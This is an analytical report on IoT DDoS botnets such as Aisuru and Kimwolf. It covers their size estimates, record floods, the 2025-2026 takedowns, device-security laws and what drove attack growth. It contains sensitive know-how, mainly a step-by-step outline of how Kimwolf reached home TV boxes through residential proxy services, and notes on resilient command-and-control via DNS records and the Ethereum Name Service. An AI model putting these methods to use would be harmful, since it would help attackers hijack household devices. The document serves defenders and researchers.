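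Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru doubled in four weeks to about 500,000 infected hosts, and that it became more stable as it grew. In September, 74% of the addresses that attacked Cloudflare were active for two days or less. Between October 1 and 9, the share of traffic from addresses that had attacked before rose from 43% to almost 87%, although new addresses joined every day. Some of that rise may be due to longer observation, since Cloudflare had more past addresses to match against.

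Aisuru's control system probably helped the operators keep their bots. The malware that Tanabe and colleagues studied was typically tied to a single C2 server, but Aisuru's bots get the current server addresses, in encoded form, from a domain's DNS text record. The operator can move the whole botnet to new servers by editing that record. The malware also encrypts its traffic with a new key for every connection, which makes the traffic harder for defenders to recognise.

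### Kimwolf and the devices behind the router

By blocking uninvited connections, home routers had protected most connected devices from malware that scans the internet for targets. Kimwolf got past the routers by entering through residential proxy networks, which sell access to other people's home connections.

According to The Hacker News, the Beijing-based proxy company IPIDEA got its network into homes through at least 600 Android apps with hidden proxy software and more than 3,000 Windows programs disguised as Microsoft software such as system updates. It also advertised VPN apps that turned users' devices into relays for strangers' traffic. It ran at least a dozen seemingly separate proxy businesses on shared infrastructure.

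Attackers could then reach a TV box as follows:

1. Somebody in the household installs an app that contains proxy software.
2. The software contacts the proxy company. The router allows this because the connection starts inside the home.
3. An attacker uses the proxy service as a customer would, but asks for a connection to a device on the home's own network instead of a website.
4. The request reaches the TV box from inside the home, and a box with insecure software accepts it.
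5. The attacker installs Kimwolf on the box.

Kimwolf's operators relied on two weaknesses: proxy services that let customers connect to the local network, and TV boxes that trusted any device on it. According to Quinn's *Two Million Android Devices Hijacked by Kimwolf Botnet*, many of the boxes were cheap, off-brand products that already contained risky software when they were sold. Manufacturers and shops had therefore sold many vulnerable devices before Kimwolf existed, as they had with cameras before Mirai.

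The security company Synthient noticed Kimwolf in August 2025. By January 2026 it had infected more than two million devices, over three times as many as Mirai at its peak. The malware can launch floods, relay other people's traffic, manage files and give the operator direct control of the device. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Kimwolf issued 1.7 billion attack commands between November 19 and 22. These can't all have been separate attacks, since Cloudflare blocked 47.1 million attacks in all of 2025.

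Researchers disagree about whether Kimwolf and Aisuru are separate botnets. According to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026), Kimwolf branched off from Aisuru, while XLab thought only that the two might be connected. Cloudflare treats them as a single botnet, Aisuru-Kimwolf, and attributes the 31.4 Tbps record to it, whereas US prosecutors counted them as two.

Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into the control panel of Badbox 2.0, a competing botnet whose malware comes preinstalled on many TV boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026). If the screenshot is genuine, the operators could perhaps have taken over those boxes without infecting them one at a time.

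### Counting the bots

Published estimates for the two botnets range from 300,000 devices to four million.

| Estimate | Botnet and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Aisuru, September 2025 | devices, as reported to XLab by unnamed sources |
| 500,000 | Aisuru, autumn 2025 | infected hosts, estimated by Cloudflare |
| more than 500,000 | Aisuru, October 24, 2025 | addresses that took part in the attack on Azure |
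| 1 to 4 million | Aisuru, later Aisuru and Kimwolf together | infected hosts, estimated by Cloudflare |
| 1.83 million | Kimwolf, December 4, 2025 | addresses that contacted a server run by XLab |
| more than 2 million | Kimwolf, January 2026 | infected Android devices |

The two lowest estimates are compatible, because a botnet that doubled to 500,000 devices in four weeks would have started with 250,000, which is close to the 300,000 reported in September.

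Azure's figure of half a million is a count of internet addresses. Such a count can be far too high for a UDP flood, because bots can forge the sender address, but *Defending the cloud* (Whalen, 2025) reports very little forgery in this attack. If the attack was as short as Aisuru's other floods, few bots can have changed address during it. Half a million is therefore probably a minimum for the number of devices that took part, although some may have belonged to other botnets.

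Cloudflare's estimate of one to four million is harder to assess because the company has not explained it. It appeared in December 2025, the same month as the estimate of 500,000. The larger figure may already have included Kimwolf. When Cloudflare repeated it for the fourth quarter, the company described the infected hosts as mainly Android TVs, whereas *Aisuru botnet* lists routers, cameras, video recorders and firewalls.

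XLab counted Kimwolf's bots by registering a C2 domain before the botnet's operators did. On December 4, other organisations took down some of the botnet's usual servers, and many bots tried XLab's server instead. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* treats the resulting 1.83 million addresses as close to a lower limit, because some bots were still using other servers and people switch off their TV boxes at night or during holidays. A one-day count avoids most double counting, though it can miss boxes that share an address.

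The number of addresses seen in an attack also depends on how long the count lasts. The 7.3 Tbps flood came from 122,145 addresses in total, but on average only 26,855 sent traffic each second. The 5.6 Tbps flood came from 13,000, of which about 5,500 were active per second. An estimate based on one second of an attack could therefore be less than a quarter of one based on the whole attack.

The most plausible reading is that Aisuru had about half a million devices by late October 2025 and Kimwolf about two million around the end of the year. The total, about 2.5 million, is within Cloudflare's range. It is also consistent with the US Justice Department's March 2026 figure, reported by KrebsOnSecurity, of more than three million devices across four botnets, including these two.

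### Floods from American homes

Steven Ferguson, a security engineer at the Australian internet provider Global Secure Layer, noticed in autumn 2025 that much more of Aisuru's traffic was coming from the United States. On October 8 the botnet sent more than 15 Tbps to TCPShield, a service that protects Minecraft servers. In Ferguson's logs, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic belonged to US providers. Among the US providers, AT&T's customers sent the most traffic, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon.

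In the 7.3 Tbps attack in May, by contrast, Brazil and Vietnam each sent about a quarter of the traffic, and the United States was only one of eight countries that together sent another third. The comparison is imperfect because Cloudflare did not say which botnet was responsible for that attack. Ferguson also ranked providers by traffic rather than by number of bots, so a few bots on fast lines could push a provider up the list. Infections may still have shifted too, as Mirai's did within days in November 2016.

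Floods of this size can also slow the connections of people whose devices are not infected. Households in the same area share parts of their provider's network, and all its customers share its links to the rest of the internet. When bots fill these lines with outgoing traffic, they can disrupt a neighbour's video call. Ferguson had seen 500 Gbps leave Comcast's network alone, much of it on the US East Coast, and expected this to cause congestion for other customers.

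Dobbins agreed that other customers suffer. Most providers can deal with large attacks aimed at their own network, but many are far less prepared for attacks that start there. Dobbins said providers were now routinely seeing more than 1 Tbps of attack traffic leave their networks. Comcast told KrebsOnSecurity that its network was unaffected and could handle the traffic. Charter said it monitored attacks in both directions and acted against them where possible. Ferguson and Dobbins work for companies that sell protection, and the providers have reputations to defend. Neither side published measurements of how much service slowed down.

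The damage on the receiving side is better documented. TCPShield, which offers free or cheap protection to more than 50,000 Minecraft servers, used the hosting company OVH's network. According to Ferguson, the attacks congested OVH's links in Miami for several weeks, and OVH then told TCPShield that it was no longer welcome as a customer. TCPShield now relies only on Global Secure Layer.

Robert Coelho, who has run protection services for game servers since before Mirai, estimated that a company needs to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity alone to withstand such attacks. That estimate applies to companies that run their own defences. A small website can instead join a large protection network such as Cloudflare's, which spreads the cost over many customers. Coelho also thought that the 15 Tbps measured at TCPShield was only part of what Aisuru had sent, since some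 traffic would have got stuck in networks that couldn't carry it.

### Renting out the bots

Resellers offer parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Cloudflare. In autumn 2025, many of its targets were internet providers that host Minecraft servers, and on some days several of them went offline repeatedly.

Mirai's creators attacked Minecraft servers too, partly so that the owners would buy protection from them. Aisuru may have a similar connection, since the man whom XLab's sources describe as its salesman also runs a protection service. He told KrebsOnSecurity in May 2025 that he had helped to develop and market the botnet but denied taking part in its attacks. Some attacks had no paying customer. Cloudflare believes that many of the attacks on telecommunications companies were tests of the botnet, and the group has said that it attacks internet providers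 "for fun".

In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had adapted the botnet for a quieter and more lucrative business, renting hundreds of thousands of devices to residential proxy services. Some of the demand came from companies and individuals who collect web pages in bulk for AI projects. They need proxies because many websites block data centres that request thousands of pages.

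Kimwolf's operators make money in similar ways. They sell bandwidth and attacks, and earn money by installing apps on the infected devices, according to the security company PolySwarm. They infect TV boxes through proxy networks and then sell the boxes' own connections as proxies.

The floods continued after the move into proxies. On December 19, Aisuru-Kimwolf began a campaign against Cloudflare and its customers that included 902 hyper-volumetric attacks, about 53 a day. The campaign's largest flood of web requests reached 205 million per second, about half of Google's record from 2023. Attacks above 1 Tbps became much rarer only after an international operation in March 2026 against both botnets and two others. Cloudflare (2026) reported 805 such attacks in the second quarter of that year and 251 in the third.

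## Takedowns of 2025 and 2026 and what grew back

Between August 2025 and March 2026, US authorities and their partners seized the control systems of five large IoT botnets: Rapper Bot, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Rapper Bot stopped attacking, but Aisuru resumed within weeks at about a third of its earlier activity. The infected devices stayed vulnerable, and rival operators competed for them. In the second quarter of 2026, just after the largest of these operations, Cloudflare recorded six times as many attacks above 1 Tbps as in the first quarter.

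### Rapper Bot

Rapper Bot consisted mostly of video recorders and home routers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* (2025), it had 65,000 to 95,000 devices and its floods commonly reached 2 to 3 Tbps. That works out to 21 to 46 Mbps per device. Prosecutors say it carried out more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims between April and early August 2025.

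Investigators traced the botnet through a control server that was hosted at an Arizona internet provider and paid for through PayPal. On August 6 they searched the home of a 22-year-old man in Oregon and took administrative control of the botnet. As of August 19, the companies helping the investigation had reported no further attacks from it.

According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the criminal complaint alleges that the operators deliberately kept Rapper Bot at a moderate size, with enough devices for powerful attacks but not so many that it attracted attention. They also allegedly limited most customers to 60-second attacks. They could probably have expanded the botnet, because the day before the search, one operator allegedly told his partner that he had found 32,000 more devices with a flaw nobody else knew about. Adding them would have enlarged the botnet by a third to a half.

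Netscout's *161 Days of Eleven11*, which uses another name for the same botnet, attributes only about 3,600 attacks to it between late February and August, a hundredth of the prosecutors' number for a longer period. Netscout counted only attacks it could link to the botnet by their source addresses. Its count also stops at the end of July, a week before the search. According to the complaint, the operators were still taking orders while an investigator sat next to one of them, so a botnet can disappear from one company's data while it is still attacking.

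Netscout expected other operators to hijack the devices again, and they did, often within minutes of a reboot. Damian Menscher of Google, quoted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*, said that the arrest had freed up to 95,000 devices and that Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them. Before that, devices seem to have moved from Aisuru to Rapper Bot, since according to the complaint Aisuru shrank while Rapper Bot was growing.

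FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* describes Aisuru as expanding to fill the gap that Rapper Bot left. The captured devices can account for only part of that growth. A quarter of 95,000 devices is about 24,000, which could add 0.5 to 1.1 Tbps to a flood at Rapper Bot's usual rate. The published record rose by 4.2 Tbps between May and early September 2025, and by another 20 Tbps by November.

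### The operation of March 19, 2026

Defenders had weakened Aisuru and Kimwolf before the police acted. Over four months, the network company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of the botnets' C2 servers, according to FastNetMon. On January 2, 2026, Synthient published the weakness that let Kimwolf into home networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that this slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, but several other botnets then copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices.

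On March 19, 2026, US investigators seized US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure that the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad used. Police in Canada and Germany moved against suspected operators at the same time, but authorities didn't say whether they had arrested anyone (Kovacs, 2026, *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation*). The four botnets together had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*).

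The same announcement lists more than 200,000 attack commands for Aisuru, 90,000 for JackSkid, 25,000 for Kimwolf and 1,000 for Mossad. These counts indicate how often customers ordered attacks, not how large the attacks were. Kimwolf, with about two million devices, issued far fewer commands than Rapper Bot, which had fewer than 100,000 devices.

The seizure cut the operators off from their bots. As with McColo in 2008, it left the devices with the same open ports and old software.

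### Aisuru at a third of its former rate

The security company Bitsight began receiving Aisuru's commands in February 2026. According to Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026), the botnet issued about 1,559 attack commands a day in the three weeks before the seizure. The number fell to zero on March 19. Bitsight detected the botnet again on April 15, through a new version of the malware. From then until late June, the botnet averaged 521 commands a day, with repeated outages of several days.

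Aisuru may have resumed somewhat earlier than April 15, because Bitsight couldn't observe it until finding the new version. The drop in commands to a third is better supported, because it rests on two months of data. But it doesn't show how many devices the operators had lost, since having fewer customers would also reduce commands.

Bitsight also tracked the operators' attempts to rebuild. In the week of March 24, the operators brought 123 new C2 addresses into use. They had replaced servers constantly before the takedown, but after the botnet returned they relied on roughly one server at a time for months. The takedown left them with a simpler system that should be easier to disrupt.

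The bots found their servers through a domain ending in .su, the old Soviet suffix, so the seizure of US-registered domains did not cover it. The domain's Russian registrar and the .su registry suspended it in the second half of March, although the operators had paid for it until June. After Aisuru returned, someone used the botnet for 215 attacks on REG.RU, a company in the same corporate group as the registrar.

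The operators then made their next control system harder to suspend. At the end of June they ordered Aisuru's bots to look for Android devices that accept connections from Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool developers use to control a device remotely. Kimwolf's bots were doing the same, using one of the same servers. Devices that accepted the connection received a separate proxy program, which looks up its C2 servers in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain. No registrar can delete an entry there, but defenders can read it and block the servers it lists. Bitsight publishes such addresses.

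Many of these devices already had malware that could relay traffic, and Bitsight couldn't explain why the operators installed a second program. The operators may have wanted a way to regain control of the devices if police seized the first control system again. When Bitsight published its findings in the summer, it had seen no further flood commands from Aisuru.

### New botnets on the same devices

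A successor was active before the March operation began. On March 18, researchers at Nokia Deepfield reported a new Mirai descendant that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). The malware got in through ADB, removed competing malware and installed apps to stay on the box. Its operators seem to have used lists of vulnerable devices instead of relying on their bots to scan for them.

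FastNetMon concludes that takedowns temporarily reduce capacity and that new variants then reuse the same devices, which fits what happened after Rapper Bot. Nobody has published a count like Menscher's for the three million devices, so it is unknown how many came under new control after March 19.

In its report on the third quarter, Cloudflare names two more variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. It also found that traffic it classifies as Mirai peaked in August at 57.23 petabytes, and that one attack lasted 49.7 hours. Cloudflare says Mirai made up 46.5% of all blocked network traffic in the quarter, but 57.23 petabytes is only 21% of the quarter's total of 272.6 petabytes. The larger percentage may cover Mirai traffic for all three months, or for August alone. Either way, variants of Mirai, which dates from 2016, produced at least a fifth of the quarter's blocked traffic.

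### Operation PowerOFF

Operation PowerOFF is a long-running international effort against booter services. Cloudflare reported that in April 2026 police in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of these services, took down 53 domains, carried out 25 search warrants and arrested four people.

Attack traffic in the first half of 2026 also peaked in April, at 165 petabytes. It then declined, and Cloudflare suggests PowerOFF as a possible reason. In the third quarter, network-level attack traffic averaged about 91 petabytes a month.

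The number of network-level attacks Cloudflare blocked, however, rose from 10.0 million in the first quarter to 13.2 million in the second and 18.2 million in the third, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). In the third quarter, 98% of these attacks stayed below 1 Gbps and 96% ended within ten minutes, which is typical of booter services. If PowerOFF reduced demand for small attacks, the effect was too small or too brief to show in these totals. US authorities seized domains of another booter service, NightmareStresser, in September, too late to affect most of the third quarter.

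### Did the largest attacks become rarer?

| 2026 | Attacks above 1 Tbps | All network-level attacks | Police action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 130 | 10.0 million | four IoT botnets, March 19 |
| Second quarter | 805 | 13.2 million | Operation PowerOFF, April |
| Third quarter | 251 | 18.2 million | NightmareStresser, September |

Cloudflare considers the March operation a possible cause of the 69% fall in the third quarter, but the timing makes this doubtful. If the loss of four botnets had reduced the number of very large attacks, the number should have fallen in April, when Aisuru was silent or barely working, yet it rose sixfold.

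The first quarter also fits this explanation poorly. Eleven of its thirteen weeks came before the seizure, and Aisuru was issuing more than a thousand commands a day in March, yet Cloudflare recorded only 130 attacks above 1 Tbps. It had blocked 1,824 very large attacks in the previous quarter. That total also includes floods of more than a billion packets per second, so the two numbers aren't fully comparable, but the change in definition is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold drop. Lumen's blocking and Synthient's disclosure may have contributed. About half of the attacks in late 2025 also belonged to a single campaign in December.

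Reflection is one possible explanation for the second quarter. Attackers had begun to use CLDAP heavily, the directory protocol used in the 2.3 Tbps flood of 2020. CLDAP attacks rose by 580% between the first and second quarters, then fell by 99.5% in the third, to 0.05% of all attacks. They must therefore have made up roughly 10 to 14% of attacks in the second quarter, or more than a million.

Aisuru and similar botnets can't launch reflection attacks, because their malware lacks the device privileges needed to forge sender addresses. Taking these botnets down would therefore not affect CLDAP attacks, which rely on reflection. If many of the 805 large attacks used CLDAP, the fall in the third quarter came mainly from the disappearance of CLDAP attacks. This is a guess, because Cloudflare doesn't break down the largest attacks by method.

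The cause of the CLDAP collapse has not been established. A clean-up of exposed servers is unlikely to have worked so fast, since even the unusually successful campaign against open time servers in 2014 took ten weeks to remove 92% of them. More likely, a few operators or booter services switched methods. Attacks that reflect traffic off DNS servers rose by 215% in the same quarter.

A second possibility is that rival botnets used the freed devices for attacks in spring, and their operators later switched to selling proxies, as Aisuru's did at the end of June. That timing would match the third-quarter fall, but there is no evidence about what most of the rivals did.

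There is good evidence that the takedown affected Aisuru, but only weak evidence that it affected the total number of large attacks. Data from three calendar quarters are too few to separate the takedown's effect from those of changes in method and in what operators found profitable.

### Other companies' counts

Netscout recorded a much steeper rise. Gibson reported that attacks above 1 Tbps or one billion packets per second increased by 1,286% in the first half of 2026, and Haberler's *NETSCOUT raporu yüksek kapasiteli DDoS saldırılarında yüzde 1286 artışa işaret etti* (2026) gives the first half of 2025 as the baseline. This is about a fourteenfold rise, though it may have started from a low number. Netscout's total count of attacks rose much less, from 8.1 million in the second half of 2025 to more than 9.1 million.

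Part of the difference probably comes from where each company measures. Cloudflare sees attacks on its own customers, while Netscout monitors internet providers and can also see floods as they leave the networks where the bots are. An increase in attacks on targets that Cloudflare doesn't protect would show up only in Netscout's data.

The two companies also seem to disagree about attack methods, though the difference is smaller than it first looks. Cloudflare wrote that attacks shifted from botnet floods to reflection in the first half of 2026, whereas Netscout found that direct attacks made up 64% of the total and gained share for the third half-year in a row. But the most common method in Cloudflare's data was the DNS flood, which accounted for 40% of attacks in the second quarter, and Cloudflare says bots send these floods directly to the victim's servers.

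Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that in Europe, the DDoS protection company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks in the first half of 2026 but measured new highs in bandwidth and packet rate. Link11 protects far fewer networks than Cloudflare, so a change in its customers could explain some of these changes.

None of the companies reported a flood above 31.4 Tbps. Kovacs still listed the 31.4 Tbps attack as the largest known in March 2026, and Cloudflare reported no larger one through September. The record has apparently stood for about a year, after rising more than eightfold in the year before. The takedowns may have contributed to this pause, but the record set in 2021 also stood for almost three years, without any comparable police action.

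### Laws on new devices

Takedowns remove a botnet's operator but leave the vulnerable devices as they were. Several governments have tried to reduce the number of vulnerable devices by regulating what manufacturers may sell.

California's law on connected devices, in force since January 2020, requires reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this requirement if it has a password unique to that device, or if it makes the owner set a new one before first use. The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 29, 2024. It bans passwords shared by all units of a product and requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates. The act doesn't set a minimum period, so a manufacturer can comply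 by announcing a very short one.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| December 11, 2027 | All remaining requirements, including secure default settings and security updates |

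Manufacturers will normally have to provide updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Importers will have to check that products comply, which matters for the cheap, off-brand TV boxes that Kimwolf infected because their makers are often outside the EU. It is unclear whether authorities can enforce the rules against thousands of small online sellers.

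A ban on shared passwords would have kept the original Mirai out of any device that complied, but it would have done much less against the botnets of 2025. Aisuru's operators used software flaws and, allegedly, a manufacturer's own update server, while Kimwolf entered through a debugging tool that required no password. The EU's requirements on default settings and updates address more of these methods, but they don't apply fully until the end of 2027.

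None of these laws requires owners to replace existing devices. Suppose that from today every new device is secure and that owners discard one in eight of the remaining old devices each year. After five years, 51% of today's vulnerable devices would still be in use. If the typical upload speed doubled in that time, their combined attack capacity would be slightly higher than that of all the vulnerable devices today.

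### Filtering and replacement by internet providers

Internet providers can act on old devices sooner. Because Aisuru's bots can't forge their addresses, a provider can match attack traffic to a customer's account and isolate the infected device. Dobbins (2025), in *Aisuru and Related TurboMirai Botnet DDoS Attack Mitigation and Suppression*, recommends that providers monitor outgoing traffic as closely as incoming traffic, block outgoing floods, and find and repair or replace vulnerable equipment on their own networks.

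Each measure affects a different term of the capacity formula. Blocking outgoing floods reduces the traffic each bot can deliver, but the device stays infected and can attack again from any network that doesn't filter. Replacing a router removes it from the vulnerable pool. Providers own many of their customers' home routers and can replace them without asking the customer to buy anything, but they don't control TV boxes that customers bought online.

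Providers have a stronger reason to block these floods than they had to filter forged addresses, because filtering mostly protected other companies' customers. Outgoing floods from Aisuru's bots exceeded 1.5 Tbps on some networks, and floods of large numbers of small packets made parts of large routers fail, which cut off customers with no infected devices. However, routers can hold only a limited number of filtering rules, and cutting off an infected home's address also stops the household's legitimate traffic. More than 800 networks have signed up for Cloudflare's free list of attacking addresses, but the number that act on it is unknown.

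Patching and replacement have removed nearly all of the vulnerable time servers that attackers used for reflection in 2014. A volunteer project counted 1.4 million of them in January 2014. By late 2025 only a few thousand were left, according to Netscout's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026). Even so, the company recorded more than 45,000 attack alerts involving the time protocol in the second half of 2025, partly because the owners of the last servers had abandoned them or were slow to patch. The clean-up required changing one program on machines that professionals often managed, whereas cameras and TV boxes come from hundreds of manufacturers and many have nobody who maintains them.

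## How much of the growth came without effort by the operators

The largest flood of November 2025 was about 30 to 50 times the size of the September 2016 floods, depending on which 2016 attack is used for comparison. By a rough estimate, passive growth, mostly faster home connections, accounts for a factor of 4 or 5, and the operators' own work for a factor of about 6. But counts of infected devices are so uncertain that passive growth could explain almost none of the rise or most of it. Floods have not clearly grown relative to the networks of the largest defenders, but attackers now need fewer bots to damage victims outside those networks.

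### The records and their growth rate

The table lists the main records since 2016, plus the floods against Krebs and Azure, which were not records but help with the comparisons below.

| Date | Size | Method | Estimated sources | Traffic per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 (Krebs) | 0.62 Tbps | direct | 24,000 | 26 Mbps |
| September 2016 (OVH) | 1.1 Tbps | direct | 145,000 | 7.6 Mbps |
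| September 2017 | 2.54 Tbps | reflection | 180,000 servers | 14 Mbps |
| November 2021 | 3.47 Tbps | probably reflection | 10,000 | 347 Mbps |
| Autumn 2024 | 3.8 Tbps | direct | unpublished | |
| October 2024 | 5.6 Tbps | direct | 13,000 | 430 Mbps |
| May 2025 | 7.3 Tbps | direct | 122,000 | 60 Mbps |
| Late September 2025 | 22.2 Tbps | direct | unpublished | |
| Early October 2025 | 29.7 Tbps | direct | 300,000 to 4 million | 7 to 99 Mbps |
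| October 24, 2025 (Azure) | 15.72 Tbps | direct | 500,000 | 31 Mbps |
| Early November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | direct | 1 to 4 million | 8 to 31 Mbps |

The average annual growth between two floods is

*annual growth = (later size / earlier size)^(1 / years) − 1*

From the Krebs flood to the 31.4 Tbps record, this gives (31.4 / 0.623)^(1 / 9.17) − 1, or 53% a year. Other choices give very different answers:

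| Starting flood | End | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs, 0.62 Tbps | November 2025 | 50-fold | 53% |
| OVH, 1.1 Tbps | November 2025 | 29-fold | 44% |
| Google, 2.54 Tbps | November 2025 | 12-fold | 36% |
| Azure, 3.47 Tbps | November 2025 | 9-fold | 73% |
| Krebs, 0.62 Tbps | September 2024 | 6-fold | 24% |

The last row shows the long-term growth rate as it would have been calculated in September 2024, when 3.47 Tbps was still the record. One year of new records more than doubled that rate. Salvador, writing in late 2024, found exponential growth over the previous decade, at different rates for bits, packets and requests.

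These records do not fit a smooth curve well. The record rose by only about 6% a year between September 2017 and autumn 2024, then more than eightfold in about 13 months. Neither the number of household cameras nor the speed of home connections grew eightfold in those 13 months.

The record attacks of the quiet years used reflection, so their size is a poor measure of what hijacked cameras could send. Packet rates help to fill this gap. According to Menscher, IoT botnets sent 445 million packets per second at a Google customer in 2015 and 690 million in another attack in 2020. In October 2025 Cloudflare measured 14.1 billion from Aisuru. The rate rose by 55% in the first five years and 20-fold in the next five. Menscher regarded the 2015 attack as an outlier, and a more typical starting point would make the early growth look faster. Even so, growth that came only from homes buying more devices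 and faster lines should not have sped up this much.

Reflection also became less common. Hiesgen and colleagues show that direct attacks overtook reflection attacks in Netscout's data in the second quarter of 2021. Netscout counted 17% fewer reflection attacks in 2022 than in 2021 and credited internet providers' joint effort to block forged sender addresses. Direct attacks depend on the bots' own connections, so this shift gave passive growth more influence over the size of record attacks.

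Extrapolating the trend has worked poorly. In 2020 Menscher plotted the largest attacks of the previous decade to estimate how much spare capacity Google would need. The 2017 attack, four times the size of Mirai's flood against Krebs, was still the largest on record in 2020, so Menscher became less confident in the curve for bits per second. The curve for web requests had risen slowly, from 2.7 million per second in 2014 to 6 million in 2020, and Menscher suspected that it understated future attacks. In 2023 Rapid Reset reached 398 million, 66 times the 2020 figure, by exploiting a protocol flaw that no curve based on device numbers could have predicted.

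### Traffic per bot

The attack on OVH averaged 7.6 Mbps per device and the attack on Azure 31 Mbps, about four times as much. These two floods are the best available comparison because both were direct and the devices in each were counted from the attack itself. The lower sizes reported for the OVH attack, 990 and 799 Gbps, would reduce its average to 6.8 or 5.5 Mbps, and the increase by 2025 could then be nearly sixfold.

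The result for the 29.7 Tbps attack depends almost entirely on which estimate of Aisuru's size one uses. The table compares each estimate with the OVH attack, on the assumption that every bot took part.

| Assumed number of bots | Traffic per bot | Devices, compared with OVH | Traffic per device, compared with OVH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 99 Mbps | 2.1 times | 13 times |
| 500,000 | 59 Mbps | 3.4 times | 7.8 times |
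| 1 million | 30 Mbps | 6.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 4 million | 7.4 Mbps | 28 times | 1.0 times |

If the botnet had 300,000 bots, most of the growth since the OVH attack came from faster devices. If it had four million, all of the growth came from having more devices, and the typical bot was no faster than a camera in 2016. The size of the flood alone isn't enough to tell which count is right.

The botnet behind the 29.7 Tbps flood attacked Azure 18 days later. If 500,000 devices took part in both attacks, average traffic per device fell from 59 to 31 Mbps. Home connections did not slow by half in that time, so the operators may have used less of the botnet's capacity against Azure, or more than 500,000 devices may have joined the earlier attack. Estimates of traffic per bot can therefore be off by a factor of two, even for one botnet within a month.

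The early estimate of traffic per device is just as uncertain. Akamai's count of 24,000 devices in the Krebs attack implies 26 Mbps each, nearly as much as in the Azure attack nine years later. Taken at face value, this suggests that devices have hardly become faster, but Akamai probably missed some of the bots.

Averages also hide differences between machines. The 5.6 Tbps flood of 2024 works out at 430 Mbps for each of its 13,000 sources, far more than an ordinary camera can send. Cloudflare counted only about 5,500 sources in a typical second, and each would have had to send about 1 Gbps. Either those machines had very fast connections or the count missed many sources.

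Cloud servers could distort the average in the same way. If Aisuru controlled 1,000 of them and each sent 10 Gbps, they would supply 10 Tbps, about a third of the 29.7 Tbps flood. The average for 500,000 home devices would then fall from 59 to 39 Mbps.

### Faster lines and better hardware

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025) reports that home fibre and more powerful IoT devices are making attacks steadily larger. This is plausible, but the report contains no measurements of either factor.

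Fibre matters because older lines upload much more slowly than they download. An ADSL line, which runs over telephone wire, uploads at about 1 Mbps, while many fibre lines upload at 100 Mbps or more. If 5% of infected homes have fibre and the rest have ADSL, the average upload speed is about 6 Mbps. If the share with fibre rises to 25%, the average becomes 26 Mbps, more than four times as much, although three quarters of the homes still have ADSL. A fairly modest spread of fibre could produce the whole increase between the OVH and Azure attacks.

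A device can't send faster than its processor and network port allow, however, and its usable speed is the lower of the two limits:

*usable upload speed = min(line speed, device speed)*

If the cameras in this example can send at most 20 Mbps, the spread of fibre raises the average only from about 2 to 6 Mbps, or threefold. Replacing them with cameras that can send 100 Mbps, while fibre stays at 5%, also raises the average threefold. Both changes together raise it from 2 to 26 Mbps, or 13-fold. That is more than the two separate gains multiplied together, so the growth can't be cleanly divided between fibre and hardware.

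National averages for upload speed are an imperfect guide to traffic per bot, because the devices in a botnet are not a representative sample of homes. Mirai had most of its bots in countries such as Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while much of Aisuru's traffic in autumn 2025 came from the United States. If operators happen to capture devices in a country with faster lines, traffic per bot rises even though nobody's connection has improved.

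Cloudflare compares a 12 Tbps flood to the bandwidth of 56,075 typical US home connections, or 214 Mbps each. At the Azure attack's average traffic per bot, the same flood would need about 380,000 bots, nearly seven times as many. An infected device seems to use only a small part of the speed people associate with a good home connection, so traffic per bot still has room to grow.

Statistics on the number of connected devices are of limited use. One estimate puts the total at 42 billion in 2022, while the surveys that Famera and colleagues cite forecast about a trillion IoT devices by 2025. Even an exact total would include many devices that botnets cannot reach.

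### Dividing the growth into causes

The causes of the growth can be estimated by assuming that each bot in the 31.4 Tbps attack sent 31 Mbps, the same as in the attack on Azure only one or two weeks earlier. At that rate, about a million bots would have taken part. That is 6.9 times as many devices as in the OVH attack, each sending 4.1 times as much, which together give the 29-fold growth.

| Cause | Estimated factor | Type of growth |
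|---|---|---|
| More insecure devices within reach of the old scanning methods | 1.5 | passive |
| Faster home lines and better device hardware | 3 | passive |
| New flaws and other new ways into devices | 4.5 | operators' work |
| Use of better-connected machines, such as cloud servers | 1.4 | operators' work |

The first factor is small because botnets that scan for victims have not grown much. Mirai peaked at 600,000 bots, according to Antonakakis and colleagues, and Satori at almost 700,000, while Aisuru had about 500,000 in autumn 2025. Hajime and Mozi did not grow in 2022 and 2023. Griffioen and Doerr concluded that IoT botnets were not self-sustaining. A factor of 1.5 may therefore be too high.

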